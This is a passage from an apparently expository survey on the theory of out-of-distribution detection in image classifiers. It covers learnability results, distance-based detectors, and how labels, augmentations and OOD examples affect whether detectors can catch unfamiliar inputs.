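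Several assumptions restore learnability. For fully connected networks, when ID and OOD data do not overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of CIFAR's size, so the result gives no practical reassurance. If only finitely many ID distributions are considered, learnability requires that each have a single detector that is nearly optimal both for the ID data and for every OOD distribution that might accompany them.

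A further assumption is that an equal mixture of ID and OOD data covers a fixed region, with a density that is neither too high nor too low anywhere in it. If the class also contains a perfect detector and is not too complex, detection becomes learnable. Roughly, a lack of ID examples in part of the region then indicates OOD inputs, because the mixture must cover the whole region.

The journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC. It also shows that, under some technical conditions, k-NN detection approaches the best possible error as the data grow for far OOD, where a minimum distance separates ID and OOD inputs. The question remains open for near OOD.

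Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the amount of data needed depend on the distribution. Even then, separation between the ID and OOD distributions doesn't make OOD detection learnable if there is no minimum gap. It is learnable if the gap $\tau$ is known, or if the distributions don't overlap and either density is smooth enough. Their procedure accepts an input only if no OOD distribution consistent with the training data could contain it. With a known gap, this means accepting every input within $\tau$ of a training example, which is a k-NN detector with $K = 1$.

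### What the graph theorems assume instead

In their theorems, Du and colleagues assume a particular set of OOD inputs and study whether the features allow a good linear probe. Fang and colleagues study whether an algorithm can find a good detector from ID data alone, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

The difference matters most for near OOD. In the labelled graph, an OOD input can arise with positive probability as an altered copy of an ID photograph. If such copies also occurred as ID test inputs, the ID and OOD distributions would overlap, and the impossibility results would apply. Du and colleagues can still compare features learned with and without labels, because they only ask which set gives the lower error bound.

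The gap condition must also hold in feature space, where the detector measures distance. An image of a Scottish Fold on grass may differ in its pixels from every known cat image, but the two-dimensional features above remove that difference completely. Wang and Li avoid part of the problem by training on wild data.

### Unusual features and unfamiliar classes

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to any use of feature distance as a test for new classes. Distance measures whether an input's features are unusual, but an input from a new class can have ordinary features. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%.

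They separate two causes of error. They train a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features to measure how much the features themselves miss, and treat its remaining error as irreducible. This "oracle" could not completely separate ImageNet from difficult OOD datasets. Even with DINOv2, a large model pretrained without labels on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on one near OOD dataset was more than five points below perfect. "Irreducible" is too strong, though, because a k-NN score can separate some features that no linear classifier can.

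The other cause is that a distance score includes directions that are irrelevant to a given set of OOD inputs. When Li and colleagues used OOD data to select the most useful directions, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them reliably from ID data alone.

Modelling the ID data more accurately doesn't solve this either. In an example from Li and colleagues, ID and OOD inputs are normally distributed with means 0 and 2, respectively, and standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the ID density treats inputs as less familiar the further they lie from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below 0, treats larger values as less familiar and reaches 92.1%. If the OOD mean were −2, the wrong model would get only 7.9%.

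Their argument mainly concerns supervised classifiers. Spectral features learned without labels may keep differences that classification doesn't need, but the background example shows they can still make a new class look ordinary. The objection is weaker for far OOD inputs. When the gap in feature space is large enough, the inputs with unusual features are the ones from unfamiliar classes, so distance works well.

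### Labels, augmentations and examples

Labels can correct the failure in the background example. Suppose both breeds appear equally often on grass and on the sofa, and label edges carry a share $s$ of the total weight. The background eigenvalue falls to $0.8(1-s)$, while the breed eigenvalue stays at 0.4. Once $s$ exceeds 0.5, two-dimensional features record breed instead of background. The Ragdoll in snow then has the same feature as other Ragdolls, and the Scottish Fold is 0.632 away from any known cat. The 83% share that Du and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 would be enough here, but the 43% they used for CIFAR-100 would not.

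This remedy needs labels that don't correlate with the background. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) tested classifiers on data where class and background were correlated, such as water birds that mostly appear over water. At a correlation of 0.7, average FPR95 was 37.35% for ordinary OOD inputs and 74.22% for OOD inputs that shared the misleading feature.

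Training with labels can also cause a model to miss unfamiliar inputs. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help to identify the disease. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves, with an information argument much like the one for the label-blindness theorem, that supervised training then discards this information, and that the model can fail on images that aren't X-rays. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) makes the same point about cross-entropy.

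Combining both kinds of positive pair may avoid the two problems. In the linear model of Xue and colleagues, the smallest-weight solution of the supervised spectral loss loses all differences between subclasses. In one simulation, the network separated the subclasses by epoch 45 but later merged them. Xue and colleagues prove that the smallest-weight solution for a weighted sum of the supervised and unsupervised losses keeps both class and subclass features. This result supports using edges between copies of one image alongside label edges, as Du and colleagues do.

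Better augmentations can have the same effect without labels. If a developer pasted the cats onto new scenes, so that two copies shared a background only 60% of the time, the background eigenvalue would fall to 0.2 and breed would rank second. Garg and Wang likewise argue in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection through the Lens of Model Generalization* that any consistent rule a model can learn from the data may support detection, whether or not it comes from true labels. But the developer has to know in advance which differences are irrelevant. Replacing backgrounds would be a poor choice if an unfamiliar background were a reason to reject an image.

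Examples of the expected OOD inputs give the most direct information about what to reject. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 99.51% on CIFAR-100 for SAL, a method trained on wild data in which a tenth of the images are OOD. But the examples have to resemble the inputs the detector will receive. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as an extra "unfamiliar" class. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

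Sometimes a model can detect unfamiliar inputs once it is given the names of the OOD classes to expect. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) collects 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. No combination of eight networks and 21 detectors reached an FPR95 below 51%, and neither did any of eight models that compare images with text. When the researchers gave one of these image-text models the names of the OOD classes, its FPR95 fell to 6.0%. The model's features already contained the necessary distinctions, but the names were needed to identify which ones were relevant. A deployed system would rarely have a complete list of OOD classes.
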